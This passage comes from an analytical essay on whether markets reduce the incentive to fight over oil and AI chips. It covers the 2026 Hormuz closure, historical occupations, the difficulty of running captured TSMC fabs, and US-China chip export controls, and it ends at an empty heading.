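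That is a good reason to expect spare capacity, but also to expect most of it to be in the Gulf, where closing the strait traps it. In July 2026 Saudi Arabia produced 8.2 million barrels a day and had capacity for 12.1 million. Yet the August edition of the *Oil Market Report* (2026), published by the International Energy Agency (IEA), counts only about 1.1 million barrels a day of usable spare capacity in OPEC and its allies combined. The IEA coordinates the emergency oil stocks of 32 industrialised countries.

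### Why the 1973 embargo missed its targets

In October 1973 Arab producers cut their total output and banned sales to some countries, mainly the United States and the Netherlands. An invented example shows why the cut mattered much more than the ban. Suppose Arab producers sell 40 units of oil, other producers sell 60, and the banned countries use 30 of the 100. With only the ban, those countries can buy their 30 units from the other producers, leaving the other 30 and all 40 Arab units for everyone else, so nobody goes short. If Arab producers also cut their output to 30 units, only 90 remain in total, and the price rises for every buyer.

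The big oil companies made roughly this swap, sending non-Arab oil to the embargoed countries and Arab oil elsewhere, which spread the shortage fairly evenly. Britain was on the Arab list of friendly countries, but when Prime Minister Edward Heath asked BP and Shell to keep it fully supplied, both refused. Such a swap works only if buyers can trade freely among themselves, which export controls forbid for AI chips.

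The market kept the 1973 Arab oil embargo from isolating the countries it targeted, but didn't protect them from the economic damage. Oil prices quadrupled, and *Crude Calculations* (Vaitheeswaran, 2026) counts the embargo among the shocks that hurt growth and set off inflation. Importers had few buffers. American producers had used spare capacity to help fill the gap during the 1967 Arab embargo, but they had none left by 1973, and importing governments didn't found the IEA until 1974.

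### What the market argument leaves out

Markets weaken sanctions but are little help against a blockade, which Kelanic sees as the only real threat to a great power's oil supply. A blockaded state can't restore its supply by offering a higher price. According to Defense Priorities, a think tank, American planners worried during the Cold War that the United States might lose a major war in Europe if Moscow cut off the flow of oil.

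The argument also does not rule out Glaser's security dilemma, because a state may build a navy to guard its tankers even if its economy could cope with losing the oil.

*Challenged Hegemony*, a book on the Persian Gulf, objects more directly, arguing that American power there has made oil more secure. If so, markets may have coped partly because American forces kept the disruptions small. Markets have seldom had to manage without that protection since President Carter promised in 1980 to defend the Gulf, so we can't tell from their record how well they would do alone. Gholz thinks the protection does more harm than good, and in Big Think's *The oil wars* he calls the American record "lousy". Iran's closure of the strait in 2026, in response to American and Israeli strikes, gives him some support.

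### Could Iran close the strait?

Two questions about a closure of the Strait of Hormuz test the argument that markets make force unnecessary: whether the world economy could absorb the loss of oil, and who would pay for it. Whether Iran could close the strait is a separate question that does not test the argument.

Before the war began on 28 February, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz, roughly a fifth of the world's supply. Iran attacked tankers, and the flow fell to an average of 2.7 million barrels a day from March to May, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). Most ships stayed away because of the danger of attack. The US Navy had argued in the 1970s that sunken tankers could not block so wide a channel, and it may have been right about that.

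The closure was partial and intermittent. Exports recovered under an interim agreement in June, then fell again when fighting resumed in July. By October the Gulf countries were exporting 18.4 million barrels a day by all routes, 26 per cent less than before the war (Schuler, *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*, 2026). Ship traffic through the strait was still about 65 per cent below normal in November, and attacks continued. Many tankers now cross with their tracking signals switched off (Business Standard, *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover*, 2026). Iran could therefore stop most of the oil for months, but some always got out, and the amount grew over time.

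### Where the replacement oil came from

The table summarizes the spring using the IEA's commentary and the May 2026 edition of its *Oil Market Report*. The summary is rough because it mixes averages for several months with output figures for April.

| | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Fall in flow through the strait | 17.3 |
| Gulf oil that left by other routes or went into storage | −2.9 |
| **Fall in Gulf output** | **14.4** |
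| Extra output elsewhere | −1.6 |
| **Fall in world supply** | **12.8** |
| Covered by the surplus expected before the war | 3.7 |
| Covered by oil from storage | 3.8 |
| Covered by lower consumption | about 5 |
| Not accounted for | about 0.3 |

Most of the rerouted oil went through pipelines. Saudi Arabia increased exports from Yanbu, on the Red Sea, from 2 million barrels a day to more than 5 million by early June. The United Arab Emirates has a pipeline to Fujairah, outside the strait, that can carry 1.8 million barrels a day.

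The table has no separate rows for two well-known responses, higher US exports and lower Chinese imports, because including them would count the same barrels twice. The United States exported a record 13.1 million barrels a day in May, nearly a quarter more than a year earlier, but some of that oil came out of storage. China cut its crude imports by 4.6 million barrels a day between February and May by drawing on its stocks and using less.

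The pre-war surplus was partly luck. Without it, storage and consumers would have had to cover about 40 per cent more.

Lower consumption accounted for a growing share of the adjustment as the year went on. Before the war, the IEA expected world oil consumption to rise by 0.85 million barrels a day in 2026. By May it expected a fall of 0.4 million, and by November a fall of 2.7 million, according to The Tribune's *Global oil market to return to surplus in Q4 2026* (2026). Over the full year, the November forecast is about 1.3 billion barrels below the pre-war one. That is nearly half of the 2.8 billion barrels of Gulf oil that the IEA's *World Energy Outlook* counts as lost by November, according to Anews (2026).

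### Did the world economy absorb the loss?

The world coped well as measured by economic growth. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, said the world was losing about 13 million barrels a day, compared with 5 million in each of the crises of the 1970s (Fortune, 2026). Yet after six months of war, Vaitheeswaran pointed out that the International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to grow by 3 per cent this year. He attributes much of this to lower demand, especially in China, where growth held steady.

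This is a better result than Gholz and Press's argument implied, since they listed a blocked strait among the few events that could be especially painful. But the buffers have shrunk. After Vaitheeswaran wrote, North Sea crude reached $136 a barrel in early October, then fell to about $93 in November. The *World Energy Outlook* warns that consumers and high prices are increasingly absorbing the impact "as other buffers are run down", according to Daily Sabah.

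The IEA also expects supply to exceed demand by 1.7 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 2026. This surplus is compatible with its warning because the recovery is mostly in crude oil. Gulf exports of refined products are still about half their pre-war level, and European diesel costs about 77 per cent more than before the war. Oil stocks on land are at their lowest since at least 2016, so another closure next year would probably do more damage than the first.

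### Stocks pledged and stocks released

Published figures for the emergency release differ, mostly because they count different things. On 11 March the IEA's members agreed to make 400 million barrels available. The IEA (2026) lists national contributions totalling 426 million barrels, but 28 million of those were extra production from Canada and Mexico, not oil from storage.

Members had released 300 million barrels by the end of July, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA*, and about 325 million by early October. The IEA said that about 100 million were still to come (The National's *IEA members support faster release of reserve oil stocks* (2026)), more than the 75 million left of the original 400 million. The IEA's figure is consistent with the national contributions, which total 426 million barrels. Some members also planned to release more than they had pledged, according to Xinhua's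 *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026).

By mid-November, 349 million barrels had been released and another 71 million were due by the end of February, according to Al Bayan's *وكالة الطاقة الدولية*. That would bring the total to about 420 million. The 100 million barrels that the G7 countries announced on 2 October should not be added to this total, because JPMorgan's analysts thought the announcement mainly meant delivering oil from the March pledge sooner, according to Geo News' *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (2026).

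The 349 million barrels equal only about an eighth of the Gulf oil lost by November. In October, IEA governments still held about 1.1 billion barrels. If those stocks alone had to cover October's shortfall in Gulf exports, about 6.5 million barrels a day, they would last less than six months.

### Who paid

Asia was the most exposed because it had been receiving about 80 per cent of the oil shipped through the strait. Shafaq News' *IEA* (2026) reports that more than 4 billion people live in countries that depend on the strait for over 30 per cent of their oil. The IEA expects world spending on imported oil and gas to reach $1.6 trillion this year, up 25 per cent. Poorer consumers in Asia and Africa have suffered the most, according to Vaitheeswaran. Fuel prices rose by nearly half in Nigeria, and Bangladesh's budget deficit widened.

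Part of what looks like market adjustment is people going without fuel because others outbid them. Countries such as Bangladesh could hardly have sent an army to the Gulf, so their not using force does not show that the market had met their needs. China's response is more informative because China had a strong military and a large need for imported oil. It coped mainly by importing less.

The market argument also depends on governments letting oil go to whoever will pay for it. China restricted its exports of refined products, and President Trump threatened to ban American diesel exports unless other G7 countries released more from their stocks. The G7 agreed to avoid such bans among themselves, but the threat shows how quickly a government can respond to a shortage by refusing to sell.

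### The same buffers for chips

Chips have fewer of these buffers, and their production is more concentrated. About a fifth of the world's oil passed through the strait before the war, while TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced chips, mainly in Taiwan.

OPEC's leaders can gain from leaving wells idle, but a chip company loses money on an idle fab because the equipment soon becomes outdated. During the 2021 chip shortage, fabs were full. Carmakers had cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic, and electronics makers had taken up the capacity. When car sales recovered, the carmakers could not get it back. The US Commerce Department found that the typical buyer's inventory of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021, so a brief stoppage at one supplier could close a car plant. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers lost $210 billion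 in revenue that year. The shortage eased in 2022 and 2023, partly because demand for phones and PCs weakened.

Memory prices have risen much more in the 2026 shortage than crude oil prices did in the largest oil supply disruption in history, even though no disaster has stopped the memory factories. Oil prices only about doubled at their peak. AI companies have outbid phone makers, leaving them in much the same position as poorer oil importers, and phone makers have to wait for new factories to relieve the shortage.

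A halt in Taiwanese chip production would be far worse. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that a one-year stoppage would cost electronics makers about $490 billion in revenue, and that permanently replacing Taiwan's capacity would take at least three years and $350 billion. These estimates predate the AI boom, so the cost is probably higher now. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics put the cost of a war over Taiwan at about $10 trillion, but much of that would come from sanctions and financial turmoil, not the loss of chips.

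AI companies could replace some of their supply by outbidding phone and PC makers. AI used only about 12 per cent of advanced processor wafers in 2025. If a tenth of advanced production continued outside Taiwan, AI companies could in principle buy nearly all of it and keep most of their supply. But they would have to adapt their designs to other manufacturers' processes, which could take a year or longer, and find a company other than TSMC to package the chips.

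They could also keep old chips running longer, or use larger numbers of less advanced ones, though both would take more electricity for the same work. Better software would help too. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard was halving about every eight months. At that rate, the same chips could do the work of about 2.8 times as many after a year. But progress might slow during a halt, because developers use a lot of compute to find these improvements.

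### What keeps running after a halt

The largest buffer is the chips already in data centres, which keep working when deliveries stop, whereas producers have to replace oil as users burn it.

Let C be the amount of compute installed today, g the factor by which it normally multiplies in a year, and d the share of chips that fail or retire in that time. After a normal year the world has gC. After a year without new chips it has (1 − d)C. Early in 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If C is 100 and 5 per cent of chips fail or retire, the results are:

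| | Installed compute after one year |
|---|---|
| Normal growth | 330 |
| No new chips | 95 |
| A tenth of the usual new chips | 119 |

A complete halt would therefore leave users with about 5 per cent less compute than today and 71 per cent less than they would otherwise have had. If growth then resumed at its old rate, the world would stay about a year behind. With a lower g of 2, the halt would leave users with about half the compute they would otherwise have had.

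Oil users would have much less time. The world used about 105 million barrels a day in 2025 and had just under 7.9 billion in storage at the end of July 2026. If all production stopped, the stored oil would last about 75 days, even if users could draw on every barrel.

A halt in chip supplies would still hurt quickly in other ways. Companies would have paid for buildings and power connections they could not fully use, and renting existing chips would become more expensive. Similarly, the chip shortage of 2021 did not stop the cars already on the road, but American used-car prices rose by more than a third that year. Phone and car makers would suffer sooner than AI users, because they need new chips for every product they sell.

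A halt would also affect the balance between rivals. Suppose the United States has 75 units of compute and China has 15, in line with their estimated shares of world capacity. If both grew by a factor of 3.3 in a year, the gap between them would widen from 60 units to 198. With no new chips for either, it would shrink slightly, to 57. China would give up its own growth too, but export controls already limit what it can get from Taiwan's best fabs, and its domestic fabs might keep running. Market buffers would do little to discourage a government from attacking Taiwan's fabs if its aim were to slow its rival rather than to get more chips for itself.

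## Occupation records and whether seizing advanced industry pays

An attacker that wanted more chips for itself would have to keep the captured factories running. Conquerors have done this with coal mines, steelworks and arms plants, sometimes at a large profit. Nobody has captured a leading chip fab, so forecasts of what one would yield have to combine the record of older industries with reasoning about how fabs work.

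In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Liberman studied five occupations of industrial societies: Belgium and Luxembourg under Germany in 1914–18, the Ruhr and Rhineland under France and Belgium in 1923–24, Japan's East Asian empire in 1910–45, western Europe under Germany in 1940–44, and eastern Europe under the Soviet Union in 1945–89. He challenged what he called the quagmire view, that nationalism makes modern countries unprofitable to occupy because people strike, sabotage and work slowly. He concluded that ruthless occupiers can suppress this resistance and make people cooperate, and that a richer country gives them more to take.

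### How Liberman kept the accounts

Liberman compared what an occupier gets from a conquered economy with what a government can mobilise from its own. If a country puts 60 per cent of its own output into a war and takes 30 per cent of an occupied country's output, the occupied economy contributes half as much for its size as the home economy. Liberman thought this ratio was about right, and that an unwilling vassal was worth roughly half a committed ally.

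The occupier also has to pay for soldiers, police and administrators to control the population, and Liberman subtracted these costs. But he left out the cost of conquering the territory, the losses from sanctions and retaliation by other countries, and the benefit of weakening a hostile neighbour. He accepted that conquest usually does not pay once the costs of fighting and retaliation are included.

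*Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), by international relations professor Alex Danchev, calls this definition of profit too narrow. Germany exploited its conquests efficiently, but those conquests also provoked the coalition that destroyed it. Danchev is right about the overall result, but Liberman's narrower question is still useful because, if occupation is profitable in itself, peace depends on other countries being ready to resist or punish an invader.

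### What Germany took from western Europe

An occupier can extract resources without seizing everything by force, as Germany did in France. The 1940 armistice required France to pay for its own occupation, and Germany set the charge at 20 million Reichsmarks a day, far more than the occupation cost. At the official exchange rate of 20 francs to the mark, that was 400 million francs a day. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, cite an estimate that this rate overvalued the mark by 50 per cent. Without that overvaluation, the charge would have been about 267 million francs a day.

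The Bank of France created the francs and credited them to a German account, and the Germans spent them on French goods. A French finance official later wrote that the Germans always paid properly, but "with the money that they stole from us". The French government tried to limit inflation by controlling wages and prices and selling bonds to the public.

| | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | French GDP (billion francs) | Payments as a share of GDP |
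|---|---|---|---|
| **1940** | 81.6 | 419 | 19.5% |
| **1941** | 144.3 | 392 | 36.8% |
| **1942** | 156.7 | 424 | 36.9% |
| **1943** | 273.6 | 493 | 55.5% |
| **1944** | 206.3 | 739 | 27.9% |

After adjusting for inflation, the payments came to 111 per cent of France's 1939 GDP. The yearly shares are probably somewhat too high, because official GDP left out a large black market. But the payments exclude goods that the Germans looted.

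Scherner and White, in *Paying for Hitler's War*, report that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered only about a tenth, a difference they attribute to politics. They also report that foreign money covered about a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs. According to Liberman, France provided about half of the income that Germany took from occupied western Europe, although the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway gave up larger shares of their own income.

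These figures are strong evidence that modern workers can be exploited under occupation. But French output also shrank, and Liberman attributes the wartime decline in western Europe to shortages of raw materials rather than resistance. This suggests that a captured fab would be hard to run, because it needs many more specialised inputs than a steelworks does.

### Doubts about the other occupations

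Liberman found that conquest did not pay in Belgium during the First World War or in the early months of the Ruhr occupation, and he thought the occupiers had not been ruthless enough. In the Ruhr, miners and railway workers refused to cooperate while the German government paid their wages. Coal deliveries recovered after Berlin stopped supporting the resistance in September 1923. This fits his argument, but the strikers may instead have given in because they ran out of money.

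Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, also suspects that the choice of cases made occupation look easier than it is. Liberman could study only countries that an invader had defeated and controlled well enough to exploit. A population that gives in quickly may also be easier to rule later, so the French case is weak evidence of how Britain would have behaved under the Nazis. If Taiwan surrendered only after a long fight, its people might be harder to rule than the French were.

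Brooks thinks the Soviet empire is Liberman's weakest case. The Soviet Union took a lot from East Germany just after the war but little from its other satellites. A study by the RAND research institute estimated that the whole Soviet empire cost up to 3 per cent of Soviet national product in 1980. Eastern Europe accounted for 64 per cent of that cost, or about 1.9 per cent of national product. As late as 1988, a report to the Soviet premier put the annual subsidy to these allies at $17 billion.

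Liberman replied that the subsidies were smaller than what the satellites spent on their armies, which served Soviet defence. Brooks doubts that Moscow could have relied on Czech, Hungarian or Polish troops after using force or martial law to keep their countries under control. Brooks has the better argument, because Soviet leaders came to see the empire as a burden. Liberman had acknowledged that newly opened archives might change his conclusion.

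### Why modern industry may be worth less to a conqueror

Brooks expects conquest to yield less from the most advanced economies than it did from older industrial ones, even if occupied workers cooperate. Skilled people can flee, and the machines they leave behind may be hard for anyone else to use. Investors are reluctant to finance risky new products when an occupier could confiscate the proceeds. Meierding found a similar investment problem with captured oil. The close supervision needed to prevent sabotage also tends to discourage new ideas.

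Production is also spread across more countries than it used to be. An army that captures a car transmission factory may find that the engines and bodies come from other countries. It can build factories for the missing parts, convert existing ones or buy the parts abroad, but all three cost money. If it sells the transmissions instead, foreign carmakers may buy them for a while but will look for a safer supplier. Without their investment, the factory will soon be out of date.

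In *Producing Security* (2005), Brooks explains the relationship between commerce and war mainly through how multinational companies organise production, whereas earlier writers focused on trade. He also argues that foreign investment can replace conquest. American companies already own much of Canadian industry, so the United States would gain little by conquering Canada. China does not have this option with TSMC, because Taiwan tightly restricts Chinese investment in its chip industry.

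Liberman doubts that knowledge-based economies are harder to exploit. Computers and better communications help people organise resistance, but they also help an occupier watch them and punish them quickly. City workers who do not grow their own food are easy to threaten with hunger, and few people can escape once an invader closes the borders. This suggests that an occupier could force many engineers to come to work, but not that it could make them solve difficult problems well.

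Neither Liberman nor Brooks has data from the occupation of a modern knowledge-based economy. Liberman measures what occupiers extracted, but nearly all his successful cases come from coal, steel and farming economies before 1946, and he extrapolates from them to later economies. Brooks has data on how production and investment have changed, but he infers the effect on conquest, and he says there are too few cases for a strong direct test.

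The optics company Carl Zeiss is one of the closer historical parallels. In 1945 American forces took dozens of its managers and scientists out of Jena, Germany, before handing the city to the Soviets. The Soviets then dismantled most of the works and moved some of the remaining specialists to the Soviet Union. A plant in Kyiv used equipment from Jena to copy a pre-war Zeiss camera and was still making versions of it in the 1980s. The people taken west set up a new Zeiss company, which now makes the mirrors in ASML's lithography machines. With coerced specialists and captured tools, the Soviets could reproduce an existing product, as Liberman would expect, but they did not gain a company that could keep improving it, perhaps partly because of Soviet central planning.

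### Running a captured TSMC fab

Even if Chinese troops captured TSMC's most advanced fabs undamaged, with the power on and most of the staff still there, the fabs would need supplies and support from abroad. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the factories inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, software and fault diagnosis. Liu had an interest in discouraging an invasion, but the dependence he described is real, and some inputs would run out much sooner than others.

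China could get service and spare parts for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines only from ASML. According to Evertiq's *ASML*, each machine costs more than €200 million, and it is doubtful that the many technicians who run them would stay after an invasion.

ASML and TSMC can also disable the machines, according to a Bloomberg report that South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* carried in May 2024. ASML told the Dutch government it could do this remotely, and the Netherlands simulated an invasion to assess the risks, according to Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*. These accounts all come from the same anonymous sources. The switch might also fail if it needs a signal from abroad, because an attacker could cut Taiwan's cables before anyone sent one. A machine that needed regular permission to keep running would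 stop when the cables were cut, but an ordinary network failure might stop it too.

Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals for advanced chips. These chemicals usually keep for less than a year, so a large stockpile would not last. China has its own chemical makers, but engineers would have to adjust and test many production steps before switching to a Chinese product.

**Designs and software.** Copying an existing chip would be easier than making a new one, because the fab would already have the masks that carry the chip's pattern. The conqueror could in principle use them without the customer's permission. New chips would require design software, a market that American companies dominate. Chinese designers could use older copies or domestic programs for some of the work, so a lack of software would probably not be the first thing to stop the fab.

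If a conqueror seized TSMC's fabs, Nvidia, Apple and other foreign customers would stop paying for chips they no longer received. A government that wanted chips more than money might accept the lost revenue for a time. But TSMC spends tens of billions of dollars a year on new equipment, and a conqueror under sanctions could not buy most of it. Finished AI processors would also still need imported high-bandwidth memory.

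Some engineers would leave before or during a war, and some would refuse to work, but others might cooperate under pressure or for money. One of the chief executives of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is a former TSMC research director, although moving for a good job in peacetime is different from working under occupation.

Chipmaking also gives reluctant workers unusually good opportunities to do damage without being caught. Suppose a chip must pass through 500 steps. If each step works 99.9 per cent of the time, about 61 per cent of the chips will be good (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61), but if that rate falls to 99.5 per cent, only about 8 per cent will be. A supervisor would have trouble telling whether such a small decline at each step came from sabotage, worn parts or a bad chemical.

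If nobody disabled or damaged the machines, the conqueror might get some advanced chips for weeks or months, with output falling as parts and chemicals ran out. It would do better with TSMC's older production lines, which use machines that Chinese engineers already know. But China can make many similar chips at home, so it would gain much less from capturing those lines.

### Threatening to destroy the fabs

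Some strategists want to make sure that an invader could not use the fabs. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that the United States and Taiwan plan to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded, preferably through an automatic mechanism, and to evacuate its skilled staff. They say the threat would work by convincing Chinese leaders that even a successful invasion would leave them worse off, so it would not depend on American willingness to fight (quoted in Hot Air's *Army War College suggests 'Broken Nest' strategy for deterring a Chinese invasion*, 2022).

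Taiwan might not carry out a threat to destroy its fabs. Once an invasion had succeeded, destroying them could no longer prevent it, and the people of Taiwan would lose their most important industry. Chinese leaders could foresee this and doubt the threat. An automatic mechanism would make the threat more credible, but it could also destroy the fabs by mistake.

The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that Taiwan would need advanced chips for its missiles during the war, so destroying TSMC would help China. In 2023 Taiwan's defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said his forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up the island's facilities. A year earlier, Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, told legislators that destroying the fabs was unnecessary because China could not run them without foreign equipment.

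The critics in The National Interest would rather threaten China with a chip embargo. An embargo would avoid the damage to Taiwan, but the threat works only while China still gets chips that an embargo would cut off. The United States has since cut China off from many of the best AI chips in peacetime. Each further restriction weakens both the embargo threat and the threat to destroy the fabs, because China loses less from either if it already gets few advanced chips from TSMC.

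### Taking the fabs away from a rival

All these plans make capture less profitable, but they don't stop an attacker from denying the fabs to others. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct* points out that China might attack to deprive the United States of chips even if it knew it could not use the fabs itself. Liberman would not count this as a benefit, because he excluded the gain from weakening a hostile neighbour.

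Suppose Taiwan makes 100 units of advanced chips a year, of which 95 go to the United States and its partners and 5 to China. The table shows what China would gain or lose in each case. A relative gain means the gap between the two sides' yearly supplies shifts in China's favour.

| After the attack | Rivals get | China gets | Change in China's own supply | China's relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
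| **Fabs work fully for China** | 0 | 100 | +95 | 190 |
| **Fabs run at a fifth of capacity** | 0 | 20 | +15 | 110 |
| **Fabs stop completely** | 0 | 0 | −5 | 90 |

Disabling the fabs would turn a large gain into a small loss if Chinese leaders cared only about their own supply, but it would remove only about half of the gain if they cared about the gap with their rivals. A remote switch or a plan to blow up the fabs would then partly serve the attacker's aim, because its rivals would lose the fabs' output too. Brooks says he is concerned with whether conquest increases the conqueror's relative power, but his arguments cover only what the conqueror can get out of the captured economy, not what its rivals lose.

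Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine in March 2022 had a similar result. Many of the staff left, the last of the plant's six reactors stopped supplying power that September, and all six were still shut down at the end of 2025. Fighting near the plant, damaged power lines and the loss of its cooling reservoir made a restart difficult. Russia got very little electricity from the plant, although its seizure deprived Ukraine of the source of about a fifth of its supply.

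The table exaggerates the case for an attack on Taiwan's fabs because it leaves out war losses, sanctions on the rest of China's economy and possible strikes on China's own fabs. TSMC is also building more capacity in Arizona, which China could not deny to the United States by taking Taiwan. An attacker that only wanted to deny chips to the United States wouldn't need to occupy the island, because missiles or a blockade could stop the fabs with much smaller losses than an invasion. Denial therefore explains a missile strike or blockade better than a landing. All of this assumes that chips affect Beijing's decision about Taiwan, which they may not.

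### Data centres and finished chips

Finished chips are much easier for a conqueror to use than a fab. They need electricity, cooling and people who can run servers, and China has plenty of all three. It could replace the previous owner's software with its own, although encryption might keep it from reading the stored data and AI models. Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contained no kill switch, so the owner might be unable to turn them off from abroad. An army could also ship the chips home, as Germany did with much of the equipment it looted from France in 1940.

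But little of the world's compute would be easy for an attacker to seize. Only about a tenth of it is outside the United States and China, and that tenth is spread over many countries. An army would have to invade the United States to take a large share of the compute outside China.

New chips waiting for shipment in Taiwan might be a better target. If world capacity grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year, an average month's new chips equal about a fifth of the capacity in place at the start of that year, which is more than China's estimated share of 15 per cent. If China found a full month's output in Taiwanese warehouses, it could more than double its compute. It is unlikely to find that many chips, since companies ship expensive chips quickly and would probably fly out as many as they could once they saw an invasion force gathering. Many of the captured processors might also lack memory or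 servers.

Any chips an attacker did seize would soon make up a smaller share of world capacity. At the same growth rate, a 5 per cent share would fall to about 1.5 per cent after one year and less than 0.5 per cent after two. The chips would still do as much computing as before, but rivals would have many more, most of them better. Large cloud companies typically write off servers over five or six years, whereas a captured oilfield can produce for decades.

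Data centres are also easier to disable than to capture, because a strike on the power supply or cooling can stop thousands of working chips at once. Such a strike would reduce a rival's compute immediately, while an attack on a fab only stops new chips from arriving. But the largest data centres are in the United States and China, so either country would have to attack the other's home territory to reach them.

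## How states have behaved in the competition for AI chips

States have competed over AI chips since October 2022, when the United States began blocking sales of the best ones to China. Their behaviour since then is the only direct evidence on whether competition for compute leads to the use of force. It covers four years and mainly one pair of rivals, so it is better evidence of how governments react to restrictions than of how often they would go to war.

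### Signs of a security dilemma

Glaser's argument about oil suggests that competition over compute could become dangerous even if nobody plans to seize it. Because it is easy to find such a pattern in hindsight, we should decide beforehand what would count as evidence. A security dilemma over compute should produce four signs:

- **Alarm:** one government takes a step to protect itself, and the other treats it as an attack.
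- **Matching:** each restriction brings a comparable one in return, and the restrictions grow.
- **Haste:** governments grab what they can now, because they expect to be worse off later.
- **Force:** exercises, deployments or military guarantees follow changes in access to chips.

Disputes over steel or soybeans also produce alarm and retaliation. Haste and force would therefore be better evidence of a danger of war.

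### American controls and their allies

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued the first broad rules. They covered advanced chips, the equipment for making them and related goods, according to WITA's *U.S. Export Controls Against China* (2024). Nvidia then designed slightly weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits, and a year later BIS tightened the limits to cover them. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools to the controls.

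The United States needs the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to enforce its export controls, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). In 2024 Washington exempted Japan and the Netherlands from part of its new controls on chipmaking tools and expected them to announce similar controls (The Asia Group, *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes*, 2024). The Dutch government doesn't let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, which should, in principle, keep China from making two- and three-nanometre chips (CSIS, *Balancing the Ledger*).

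The United States has sometimes loosened its policy. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers.

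The rule that followed in January 2026 capped a company's shipments to China at half of what it shipped to American customers, required the chips to pass independent tests in the United States, and imposed a 25 per cent tariff on them as they passed through the country (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). By May, BIS had allowed four Chinese companies to buy 272,000 AI chips (Eastland and Ford, *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*). One of them, Alibaba, got approval for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted (Business Today, *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*).

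In November 2026 BIS extended its controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H200s, which is enough for many businesses but far too few to train a leading AI model.

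The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for some approved organisations (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). The Emirates had already signed the Pax Silica declaration, so signing it does not guarantee unrestricted access to American chips. The declaration covers supply chains and does not promise military defence.

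### How China has responded

China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the US export controls. Its national semiconductor policy dates from 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), so we can't attribute all its later spending on chips to American pressure. But the controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy domestic chips, even inferior ones. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, although he had an interest in showing that the controls worked.

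China has also kept out American chips that the United States allowed it to buy. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that when Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each (Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*). Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s to China. The stock in Hong Kong was three times the number of chips Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025.

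China's most effective retaliation has been to restrict minerals. In December 2024, a day after the new American chip rules, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, it required licences to export seven rare earth elements, and it widened those controls in October. China produces 91 per cent of the world's refined magnet rare earths, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026), so these controls threatened carmakers and arms manufacturers as well as chip companies.

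Chinese buyers also smuggle chips. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, diverted restricted chips to China, according to Fakti.bg's *Expert*. These allegations concern companies and middlemen and do not establish that the Chinese government directed the smuggling.

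Almost everything the two governments have done specifically about chips has been economic:

| Act | Kind | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| American controls on chips, tools, memory and rented compute | Economic | National security |
| Chinese mineral controls | Economic | National security; widely seen as retaliation |
| Chinese limits on H200 imports | Economic | Less dependence on American technology |
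| Japanese and Dutch tool controls; Pax Silica | Economic | Secure supply chains |
| Chip smuggling | Covert | None; the smugglers profit |
| American arms sales to Taiwan | Military | Taiwan's defence |
| Chinese exercises around Taiwan | Military | Opposition to Taiwanese independence |

### Checking the record

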